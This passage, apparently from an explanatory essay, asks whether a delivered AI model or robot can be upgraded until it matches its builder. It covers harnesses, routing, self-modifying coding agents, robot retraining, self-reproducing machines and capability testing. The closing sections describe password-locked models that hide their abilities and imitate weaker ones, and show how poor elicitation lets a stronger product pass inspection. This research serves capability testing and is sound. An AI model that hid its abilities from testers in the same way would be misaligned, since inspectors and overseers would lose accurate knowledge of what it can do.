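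A model can also improve by training on a stronger model's answers. Researchers trained Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, on detailed answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca then roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, and the extra training took only about 2.5% as much computation as its original training. This method can't improve the strongest models, because there are no stronger models to supply the answers. But under the weaker-product rule, every product is weaker than its builder, so an owner with access to both could train the product on the builder's answers and close much of the gap.

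In another study that Davidson and colleagues review, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer checked the solutions, and the models trained on the correct ones. This produced a CEG above 22 and used about 0.04% of the original training computation. The method works best where a program can check the answers. A developer can fine-tune a model before release to estimate what later owners might achieve.

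### Tools

A model must learn to call tools before it can use them. Toolformer's developers had to train it to do this, but METR's 2024 tests relied on a tool-calling feature already built into GPT-4. With a model like that, a customer can add a calculator, a browser or a database by writing ordinary code, without changing the weights. The cost is mostly the programmer's time and the price of the tool.

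An AI model can do some tasks only with tools. Researchers connected GPT-4 to web search and laboratory robots, and the combined system planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals. Davidson and colleagues give no CEG for results like this, because a language model on its own could not move liquids between containers however long it was trained. An inspector who ranked machines by their training would miss this kind of gain.

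### Scaffolding

The software around a model can change its score even when it adds no outside tools. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on simple games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on the levels a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that passes information between model and game, and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize published both results on the same day in September 2026.

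ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model write notes to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations so they fit in the model's memory.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. As a result, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again at every move and gradually lost the record of what it had tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and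 it produced about a sixth as much text.

The two headline scores for Astra come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, so comparing scores at the same setting is fairer. The costs are for the whole test, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
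| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Provider Adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every setting. Raising Astra's score from 62.7 to 98.6 costs almost nothing for anyone who can choose how to run it.

This may not count as a gain after delivery. OpenAI trains its models to rely on these features and includes them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. For customers of those products, the higher score is closer to Astra's capability at delivery, and the standard harness removes some of that capability. This may also explain why METR's additions helped GPT-4 so little. METR was adding to a setup that already worked, while the Provider Adapter restored a memory that Astra had learned to use in training.

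If an inspector tested a builder with the Provider Adapter and an exact copy of it with the standard harness, the copy could score 37 points lower and wrongly pass. News reports made a similar mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

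Outsiders can write scaffolding too. Strands Agents, which publishes a toolkit for building agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its software, against an official score of 30.16%. This is the vendor's own figure, and the two scores are comparable only if they cover the same games. If the result holds up, anyone could make the same improvement without Anthropic's help, because the toolkit is open source.

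### More computation per answer

Improvements like these are examples of what Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call "non-model gains" because they don't come from a better base model. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, separate three main types. Systems gains come from tools, scaffolding and narrow fine-tuning. Inference gains come from using more computation per answer, and asset gains come from restricted data, expertise or equipment.

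An owner can give a model more computation by letting it reason for longer or by having it make many attempts and choosing among them. With AlphaCode, a model that solves programming problems, a version with 300 million parameters that made a million attempts per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters that made a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much computation to train. Both versions used programs to filter and select answers, and without these programs most of the extra attempts would have been useless.

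Goemans and colleagues cite newer examples. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers used a method that repeatedly combines its own candidate answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

Anyone who can pay for the computation can use this route, but they must pay again for every answer. That may be too expensive for a company with millions of users. The repeated expense matters less for the weaker-product rule, because a product needs to perform well only once to build a strong machine. An inspector who assumes everyday running costs could therefore set the budget too low.

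But the benefit can run out. METR's agents stopped improving by the time they reached their limit of 500,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. More reasoning helped Astra far less with the Provider Adapter than with the standard harness, because its scores with the adapter were already near the top.

### Restricted data and equipment

A model may do better with resources its developer lacks, such as classified research, unpublished software flaws or a specialised laboratory. Few people have them, but those who do may be able to connect them to a model cheaply. The developer can't test the result before release without access to the same resources.

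There is no good public measurement of this kind of gain. Goemans and colleagues suggest that it could be large, citing Davidson and colleagues for gains from specialised data equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training. The nearest figure in Davidson and colleagues' work is a CEG of about 1,700 for Minerva on a mathematics test. But Minerva learned from scientific papers, not secret data, and the estimate depends on the formula that produced some implausible results. A direct comparison of models supports only a gain of more than 67. We therefore can't say whether a government with secret data could improve a model slightly or enormously.

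Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the base model still sets the limit. Many impressive systems, such as Google's Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown software flaw, depend on models at or near the frontier. They accept this but reply that upgrades give more people access to dangerous abilities, even when the upgrades don't raise the highest level anyone can reach. This reply is strong against the weaker-product rule, because a product only has to match its builder to undermine the rule.

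### Combining models

A group of models can do better than its strongest member because different models fail on different questions. In one comparison, the raw version of GPT-4 beat Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 on medical genetics by 97.0% to 92.0%, but Med-PaLM 2 won on professional medicine by 95.2% to 93.8%. An owner could use both models' strengths with a good router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly.

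Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated the most that routing could add. They ran 21 models ten times each on the questions in 16 benchmarks. A perfect router would have made 54% fewer errors, on average, than the best single model for each benchmark. It could also have matched the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost, because a cheap model is often good enough.

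The 54% figure averages the percentage reductions in error on each benchmark, so a test on which the best model makes almost no errors counts as much as one on which it makes many. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which cuts the average error rate by only about 36%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line test, the score rose from 40.8% to 49.0%.

Fowler and colleagues had to correct for luck, because picking the model with the best record makes a group of models look better than it is. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and each tries ten times, the luckiest will get about eight right on average. The correction lowered the estimate for one programming benchmark from 53.6% to 49.1%.

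The gains are larger if a judge can choose among finished answers. When every model makes ten attempts and a perfect judge picks a correct answer whenever there is one, average accuracy reaches 95.2%, accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rises to 74.2%, and errors fall by an average of 82%. This costs about 55 times as much as using the best single model, not counting the cost of the judge.

These figures are upper limits, since no real router or judge is perfect. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that develops routing software. Still, the study shows why testing products one at a time may not be enough. Anyone who can buy access to several models can combine them, and a product weaker than its builder may correctly answer questions that its builder gets wrong.

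### Agents that rewrite their own code

In self-modification, the machine upgrades itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Darwin Gödel Machine* with a coding agent, a model with software that lets it read, write and run code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin version changes itself and tests the result.

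The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its successors. In each round it selects an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines records of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if the agent can still edit code.

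Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent could view and edit specific parts of a file, while the original could handle only whole files. The best agent also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to choose between them.

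Part of the measured gain came from selecting agents on the same tasks used to score them. The score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, and 16.5 points on the full benchmark.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. These faults would have affected the agent's scores both before and after its changes, so they probably don't explain the whole rise, but they make 50% a poor estimate of the share of real problems the agent could solve. The gain on Polyglot, whose problems are less likely to appear in training data, is better evidence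 that the agent improved.

The agent did not change its model, which was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the SWE-bench run. It also could not change the tests or how the system chose which agent to modify. A successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which had been fixed in the earlier system.

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
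|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tools and working methods | Changed | Changed |
| Procedure for deciding what to improve | Fixed | Changed |
| Choice of which agent to modify | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tests | Fixed | Fixed |

Hyperagents made gains on Polyglot comparable to the earlier system's. They also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots, where the earlier system struggled without special adjustments. Some of the better procedures, such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking past performance, also helped the agents on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The experiments show that an agent can improve how it improves itself, but the researchers don't claim that progress sped up with each round.

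A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and substantial fees for using the model, but it did not require access to the weights. Copying the resulting code to other models costs almost nothing, though some may gain much less from it than others. The researchers ran the best agent's software with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the search, and the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the same software raised the score only from 23.0% to 33.0%.

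Two of the best agent's ancestors in the search scored lower than their own parents. An inspector who compared only scores at delivery would have approved both, yet their line later produced an agent that beat every earlier one. Whether the later gains broke the weaker-product rule depends on whether each new version counts as a new machine or as the same machine after an upgrade.

Other systems try to predict which agents will have strong descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), rates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants instead of by its own score. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) improves how an agent decides what to change by comparing results across tasks and family lines. Earlier agents usually learned from one failure on one task.

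Some agents change themselves while they work. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent builds and revises its own tools as it solves a software problem. The agent that finishes a job therefore differs from the one an inspector would have tested at the start. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which does not change its coding agent but replays past discoveries to improve its strategy for exploring new ones.

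A model that kept updating its own weights would go further than any of these. Goemans and colleagues call this continual learning and note that such models often get worse at old tasks as they learn new ones, which is one reason most current language models stay fixed after release.

### Why the gains can't be added together

We can't estimate a product's potential by simply combining the gains from each route, because those gains overlap. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent improved partly by making several attempts, so its gain from self-modification includes a gain from more computation. Multiplying the gains from five upgrades, each with a CEG of 5, would give 3,125, but Davidson and colleagues expect the combined effect to be much smaller.

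AlphaCode's developers applied six changes one after another and measured the effect of each. A version with a billion parameters solved 6.7% of the problems before the changes, then 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2% as each was added. Three of the changes slightly lowered the score, and most of the gain came from the fourth and fifth.

The gain from a single change also varies between tasks. One method that lets a model look up similar passages of text had a CEG of 43 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, but almost no effect on two other collections. An upgraded product might therefore surpass its builder in one subject but remain far behind in another.

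Published gains are also likely to be larger than typical ones. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers may choose tests that favour their methods, and are more likely to report a comparison with larger models when their method does well. METR, unusually, reported an increase too small to be statistically significant. But selective reporting doesn't limit what an owner could achieve, since the best upgrade for a particular model may be one nobody has tried yet.

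## What can a delivered robot become?

Retraining, tools and scaffolding change only a machine's software, and no program can lengthen a robot's arm or add a motor. Still, an inspector can't assume that a robot with a weaker body than its builder's will stay weaker, because its software often uses less than its body can do, and owners can change the body as well.

### Which limits survive a software update?

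| Property | What the body fixes | What software can change |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | The most force that the motors, gears and joints can bear | How much of that force the robot may use, and in which positions |
| Reach | The length of the arm and the size of the gripper | How the robot moves its base, turns an object or uses a tool |
| Precision | Looseness in the joints and the smallest movement a motor can make | Correction of errors that the sensors can detect |
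| Sensors | Which signals the robot receives, such as light or force | What it infers from those signals |
| Energy | The capacity of the battery | How much energy each movement wastes |

A software update can increase the load a delivered robot can lift. In September 2024 the Danish company Universal Robots announced an update that raised the maximum load of its UR20 arm from 20 to 25 kg and of its UR30 arm from 30 to 35 kg (Universal Robots, 2024). The higher limits include the gripper and apply when the arm works in what the company calls the top lift position. Crowe (2024) reported in *Universal Robots increases payload capacity of UR20, UR30 cobots* that the update was free and also worked on arms that customers already owned.

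An inspector who relied on the UR20's rating at the time of sale would have recorded a limit of 20 kg. Once the company had tested and released the software update, an owner could raise that to 25 kg in minutes, with no new parts and at almost no cost. The motors and joints must therefore have been able to carry the extra load already. Further updates could raise the limit only as far as this hardware allows.

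People can also mistake a software limit for a limit of the robot's body. Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks that he thought existing methods could not manage. In a passage reprinted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he says he expected spreading peanut butter to need force sensors and using a key to need a hand with many fingers. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots did both with cameras and simple pincer grippers.

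Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for the company's robot. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange. Retraining could not overcome either limit, but a metal tool let the robot peel the orange. An inspector could not have told from a low score on these tasks whether the robot needed a new body, a cheap tool or better software.

### Teaching a robot new tasks

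The robots in these tests run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. People usually teach it a task by steering the robot through it by remote control, then fine-tuning the model to copy what they did. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of data for most of the Olympic tasks, and the robots then succeeded 52% of the time on average.

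The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had no earlier training on robots, and it succeeded at none of the tasks. Nine hours were enough only because the company's own model, π0.6, had already learned from a large amount of robot data, so the upgrade is easy only for someone who has such a model.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a real robot's average success rate on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. Researchers had first fine-tuned the robot on 40 to 200 human demonstrations per task. The reinforcement learning used feedback from a world model, which predicts the results of the robot's actions. The success rate rose by about 46 points on a task involving a laptop but only 5 on one involving a duck, which the robot already completed 95% of the time.

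Some upgrades leave the control model unchanged. In *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026), a robot trained only to open a cabinet could look up recorded movements in a database. After the researchers added recordings of human hands placing a bottle and closing the cabinet, the robot placed the bottle in 80% of attempts and closed the cabinet in 30%, compared with 10% and 0% for a model without the database. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

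The robot had already learned to follow recordings of hands, so nobody had to retrain the model or steer the robot to add a task. An inspector who only checked whether the model's weights had changed since delivery would miss this upgrade.

### Does a better robot also learn faster?

*How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) compares how quickly six control models learn simulated tasks. Two came from Physical Intelligence and four were successive versions of NVIDIA's GR00T. The table gives the success rates of five of them on ten short tasks that differ in the layout of objects. The demonstration counts are totals for all ten tasks, so 50 demonstrations means about five per task.

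| Model | 25 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.0% | About 94% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 44.8% | 73.0% |
| π0 | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 27.5% | 60.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4.5% | 30.8% |

With the full set of 432 demonstrations, all five models reached success rates of 97% to 99%, so an inspector who used that many would find almost no difference between them. With 50 demonstrations, the best model succeeded about three times as often as the worst.

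Capability at delivery did not predict these results either. Their developer says N1.6 and N1.7 are better than N1.5 at tasks without extra training. Yet N1.5 needed fewer demonstrations to learn three of the four sets of tasks, and the newer models were slightly ahead only on the fourth, which had longer tasks. N1.5 therefore ranks below N1.7 at delivery but above it after 50 demonstrations of most kinds of task, so the two change places after an upgrade, as the invented products P and Q do. All of this evidence comes from simulation, and results on real robots could differ.

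How much an owner can upgrade a robot also depends on which parts of its model they can retrain. These models have one part that interprets images and language and another that produces movements. When Chand and Villa Floran retrained only the movement part on the full set of longer tasks, π0.5 succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 98% when they retrained everything. The same restriction changed the results of the three newer GR00T models by at most 6 points. An owner who can retrain only the movement part could therefore upgrade a robot that runs on one of those GR00T models almost fully, but not one that runs on π0.5.

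### Moving a skill to another body

An owner can also give a robot a new skill by installing a control model that learned it on a different robot. *π0.7* (2026) describes a later Physical Intelligence model that learned to fold laundry mainly on light two-armed robots. The company then ran the model on a pair of larger, heavier industrial arms, the UR5e, for which it had no folding data. The model folded shirts in 80% of attempts.

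Ten experienced human operators tried the same task by remote control and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had used the light robots extensively but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better, instead of simply repeating the movements it had learned. Operators of the light robots had often tilted the gripper to pick up cloth.

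In the developer's own tests, success rates were generally 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks. The developer finds it hard to determine which tasks were really new to the model because the training data is so large.

The UR5e arms needed no new demonstrations, although people had recorded many on other robots. For longer tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a person had to instruct the model one step at a time. The company then trained a second model on these instructions to replace the person. The robot performed about as well as it had with the human coach, and nobody had to demonstrate the movements.

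Other transfers need more training or work less well. In simulation, the model in *LAP* (2026) reached 78% success on new bodies after one pass through the training data and 96.8% within six passes. *RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) describes adapting a model to a cable-driven robot by reinforcement learning alone, without demonstrations on that robot. The model followed commands to move in four directions 53.5% of the time, but succeeded in only 39 of 400 attempts when the command named an object.

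A robot can also lose one skill while gaining another. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that a model's success rate at placing objects fell to 0% after it was fine-tuned only on picking them up. Adding demonstrations that the model had produced itself reduced this problem. Compared with training on human demonstrations alone, this raised success from 65% to 90% at picking up cubes and from 40% to 90% at inserting a gear with two arms.

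### Robots that add parts to themselves

Some robots can attach an extra limb to themselves, which software can't provide. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024) built robots from motorised bars with magnets at both ends. Each bar can extend from 28 cm to 43 cm. They use "robot metabolism" to mean that a robot grows using only energy and parts like its own, without help from outside machinery.

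A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three bars in a triangle can steer around obstacles. Six can form a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces), which can topple itself onto obstacles. In the experiments, a tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope.

With the extra bar, the robot took shorter but quicker steps, moving about 0.20 body lengths in 16 seconds instead of 0.27 in 36. Its speed varied a lot, and the researchers left out recordings in which robots got stuck or left the course. The measured speed therefore applies only to successful walking and doesn't show how reliably the robot would finish a journey.

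People gave the robots a lot of help. They made the seven bars in advance, each from materials costing over $200, and an operator controlled them from a keyboard, partly by starting prepared movement programs. The researchers also built a course with slopes, a ledge and an obstacle to help the flat six-bar shape fold into a tetrahedron. They adjusted the course over 37 attempts while the operator learned to control the robot. The robot first formed a tetrahedron on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

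A simulation with random movements shows how much the operator mattered. In 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, the bars formed the flat six-bar shape 44.3% of the time but never a tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues argue that a tetrahedron would eventually form by chance in a longer simulation, but they have not shown this.

They also had one robot help build another. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot and lifted the centre of a flat group of six bars. The bars then joined to form a second tetrahedron. The researchers tried different arrangements over 61 trials, and after the last change the process worked in three of ten attempts.

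The new tetrahedron had no walking stick, so it was slower than the robot that helped to build it. An inspector who ranked robots by speed would probably pass it under the weaker-product rule. But the earlier experiment had shown that a tetrahedron could gain a walking stick by picking up one more $200 bar. The researchers did not carry out both steps with the same robot, but the two results together suggest how a physical product could match its builder soon after delivery.

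This kind of growth is limited because a robot's weight rises in proportion to the number of bars, while the magnets' holding force rises more slowly. Three-dimensional robots with more than four connectors at one joint are therefore more likely to break. Even the robot on the platform could not hold a whole tetrahedron with its magnets, and had to rest its walking stick on the edge of the slot.

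### How long can a line of robots continue?

Even if a robot can build another, its line of descendants may soon end. *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems* (Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy, 2011) introduced generation rank, which measures how far a machine's line of descendants can keep reproducing. *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems* (Menezes and Kabamba, 2008) explains how to calculate it.

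We list all the machines and remove those that cannot build any machine on the list. We then remove those that cannot build any machine still on the list, including another of their own kind, and repeat this until no more drop out. A machine's rank is the number of rounds it survives before it drops out. Machines that never drop out have full rank, which equals the number of rounds needed to remove all the others.

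| Machine | What it can build | Generation rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | Another A | 3 (full rank) |
| B | C | 2 |
| C | D | 1 |
| D | No machine | 0 |

Here D drops out in the first round, C in the second and B in the third. A remains however many rounds follow.

A machine below full rank can build only machines of lower rank, so its line of descendants must end. For example, B has rank 2, and if it could build another machine of rank 2, it would survive the third round and its rank would not be 2. A can avoid this decline by building another A, but if it builds a machine below full rank, none of that machine's descendants can reach full rank.

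Kabamba and colleagues prove that rank falls from parent to descendant in most cases, and that a machine can avoid the fall only if its rank meets a threshold. For a finite list of machines, the threshold is full rank, which we can calculate, whereas von Neumann could only guess at his threshold.

If we used generation rank as a machine's level, machines below the threshold could not break the weaker-product rule, so the rule would be needed only for machines at the threshold. But the theorem applies to a fixed list of machines with fixed abilities. An upgraded robot is in effect a different machine on the list and may have a higher rank.

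Rank also depends on supplies. In Menezes and Kabamba's definition, a machine builds by working on a resource, which can itself contain machines. A robot that can assemble a copy of itself from finished motors may have full rank in a well-stocked warehouse but rank 0 where there are no motors. Similarly, the tetrahedra could keep building others only while people supplied bars, a suitable course and an operator.

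### How feedback can keep a line going

Kabamba and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated robot arm with two joints. The arm assembles another arm from finished parts. It reproduces successfully if it places every part within an allowed error. Without correction, errors can grow from one generation to the next until reproduction fails.

Suppose an arm can build a working copy only if it misplaces parts by no more than 1 mm. If the first arm misplaces parts by 0.4 mm and each new arm's errors are 1.5 times as large as its builder's, the second arm misplaces parts by 0.6 mm, the third by 0.9 mm and the fourth by 1.35 mm, so the fourth can't build a working fifth. These numbers are invented, but a line of arms can die out this way even though every arm before the last reproduces successfully.

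The researchers then added sensors to the simulation to measure the errors and feedback control to correct them. This stopped errors from building up, and reproduction continued. The ranks they calculated agreed with both results. In the invented example, feedback that kept every arm's error at 0.4 mm would let the line continue as long as parts were available.

An inspector might approve an arm because its line would end after three more generations. If the arm's owner later adds a sensor and a control program to provide feedback, the line could continue indefinitely, but only if every descendant gets them too. Each arm must be able to fit the next one with a sensor and copy the program, or someone else must keep doing so. If the upgraded arm builds arms without sensors, their errors start to grow again and the line gains only a few generations.

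Error correction has also worked in real objects. *Machines making other machines* (Levine, 2005) describes blocks at MIT that join to copy an existing structure. The system uses a small set of rules to detect and remove misplaced blocks. As with the simulated arm, people supplied the parts and the machines only assembled them.

### When the stronger machine can't copy itself

A machine that can copy itself is not necessarily more capable in other ways. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two designs for a nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that would build products from molecules. Machine 1 makes tiny blocks from simple chemicals and then assembles the blocks. Machine 2 only assembles ready-made blocks, which is perhaps a tenth of what Machine 1 does.

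Both machines can make the same range of products, including machine 2. Neither can make machine 1, because its block-making equipment is too complex. Machine 2 can therefore copy itself, while machine 1 can't. How the machines rank depends on which ability we measure.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of production steps it can do | Machine 1 ranks higher |
| Range of products | Equal |
| Ability to copy itself | Machine 2 ranks higher |
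| Generation rank, with blocks supplied | Equal |

Machine 1 can't copy itself, but it can build machine 2, which can then build further copies of itself. The machines therefore have equal generation rank.

If a regulator ranked the machines by how many production steps they can do, the weaker-product rule would allow machine 1 to build machine 2. The rule would still forbid machine 2 from copying itself, because the copy would not be weaker. But the inspector would have approved a machine that could already start an endless line of machines without any upgrade.

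Foresight Institute argues that self-replication is a poor measure of risk. A government trying to develop its own nanotechnology would gain more from machine 1, even though only machine 2 can copy itself. This is a good reason not to judge every danger by whether a machine can copy itself. But for preventing endless building, machine 2 is the greater concern as long as someone supplies it with blocks.

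## Can testing show that a product is weaker than its builder?

In most of the examples so far, the inspector knew what each machine could do. A real inspector would have to find out by testing, and tests are much better at showing that a machine can do something than that it can't. A machine that passes a test can do at least what the test required, but a machine may fail because it lacks the ability or because its testers chose the wrong instructions, tools or time limit. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for language models, where an untried prompt might bring out an ability that all the earlier prompts missed.

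### Why poor testing favours the product

An inspector can certify that a product is weaker than its builder only by showing that the product's upper limit is below the builder's lower limit. The upper limit is a score that the product can't exceed after any upgrade within the budget. The lower limit is a score that the builder could certainly reach when it built the product.

Testing directly gives a lower limit on the builder's ability, because a builder that has scored 60 can score at least 60. If the testers did a poor job and the builder could have scored 70, the inspector will reject some products that are weaker than the builder. This inconveniences their owners but doesn't let a strong product through.

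Poor testing of the product has the opposite effect, because it can make a product that is stronger than its builder look weaker. If testers get a score of 50 from a product that could score 65, it may pass as weaker than a builder that scores 60. The difference between what testers got from a model and what it can do within the same budget is called the elicitation gap. This gap is harmless in the builder's tests, but in the product's tests it can lead to the approval of a product stronger than its builder. An owner who wants approval also has a reason to keep the product's tests short.

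Testers can still overstate the builder's ability. If they fine-tune the builder to see how well it can do, they are measuring a stronger machine than the one that built the product. A lucky run or leaked answers would also make their lower limit on the builder's ability too high.

### A margin for later upgrades

No test directly measures a product's upper limit, so an inspector might estimate it by adding a safety margin to the product's score. If the builder scores 60 and past upgrades of similar machines added up to 15 points, the margin would be 15 and a product would have to score below 45 to pass. A product that scores 52 would fail, even though it is weaker than the builder at delivery, because a 15-point gain would bring it to 67.

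The largest past gain may not be the largest possible one. If the record contains 19 upgrades and the next is no different in kind, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the largest, so the next upgrade has a 5% chance of adding more than 15 points. If 20 owners each upgrade a copy of the product in their own way, the total rises to 39 upgrades, and the chance that one of the new ones is the largest is 20 in 39, or 51%. If the product scored just under 45 before these upgrades, there would be about an even chance that at least one copy would match its builder.

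This calculation assumes that upgrade methods don't improve, which is optimistic. It also assumes that the inspector knows which past upgrades are similar. Measured gains in AI models range from zero to tens of points, so the choice of past upgrades could affect the result more than the arithmetic does.

The inspector must also allow for chance. If a score is the percentage of questions a machine answers correctly, a short test gives only a rough estimate. The table applies the usual 95% margins of error to the product that scored 40 and the builder that scored 60.

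| Questions in the test | Product's upper limit, including 15 points for upgrades | Builder's lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.6 | 50.4 | Fails |
| 1,000 | 58.0 | 57.0 | Fails |
| 2,000 | 57.1 | 57.9 | Passes |

The product is 20 points behind its builder in every row but passes only on the longest test. Tests of difficult work rarely have thousands of tasks. METR's 2024 test of GPT-4, for example, had 195.

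### Does equal effort solve the problem?

Testers could give both machines the same number of hours, the same tools and the same computing budget. If they then miss the same number of points on each, the errors cancel:

measured lead of the builder = true lead + points missed on the product − points missed on the builder

Suppose the builder could score 70 and the product 72. Testers who miss 10 points on each will record 60 and 62, and the inspector will correctly reject the product. Testers who miss 10 points on the builder and 30 on the product will record 60 and 42. The product then passes, even with the 15-point margin.

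Testing the builder and the product for the same number of hours doesn't guarantee that their capabilities will be measured with equal error. People may have used the builder for a year and learned how to get good work from it, while the product is new to everyone. Running both on the same software can also favor one of them. For example, ARC Prize's standard harness put GPT-6 Astra at a disadvantage.

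Testing both with equal effort also leaves out later upgrades, which count for the product but not for the builder. It is therefore safer to put more effort into testing the product. Underestimating the product is dangerous because it could wrongly pass as weaker than its builder, while underestimating the builder only makes the inspection stricter.

### Hiding abilities to see whether testers can find them

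Testers who fail to find an ability usually can't tell whether it was there. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by using password-locked models, whose hidden abilities they knew in advance. Without the password, each model imitated a much weaker one. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to answer like one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the resulting score with the model's score when given the password.

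The main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. Fine-tuning on good examples worked well on most of them. When answers were long, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information.

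Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and usually did so even when each area had its own password. But training on a subject outside the locked ones did little to unlock them. An inspector therefore needs some good examples from the right field, but not from every part of it.

Fine-tuning recovered less of the locked models' capability when it used poor examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models then did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password, and adding more examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model.

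An inspector applying the weaker-product rule can use the builder's answers as examples. If the product is weaker, those answers may be good enough to bring out its full ability. If the product is secretly stronger, the builder is in the same position as Llama 7B, and its answers may bring out only part of the product's ability. But the locked models still overtook Llama 7B, and a product that overtakes its builder fails the inspection. This suggests that the builder's answers could expose a product that is too strong, even if they don't show how strong it is.

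Testers who lack good examples can use reinforcement learning if they can recognise correct answers. In one method, a locked model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, then repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, as long as the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough to start from. The results were worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there was rarely a good solution to reward.

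Reinforcement learning failed completely when the researchers locked a model so that it produced random text without a password. The model still had its full ability when given the password, but without it, the model never produced a good answer for training to reinforce. Testers who relied on reinforcement learning alone would have recorded a score near zero.
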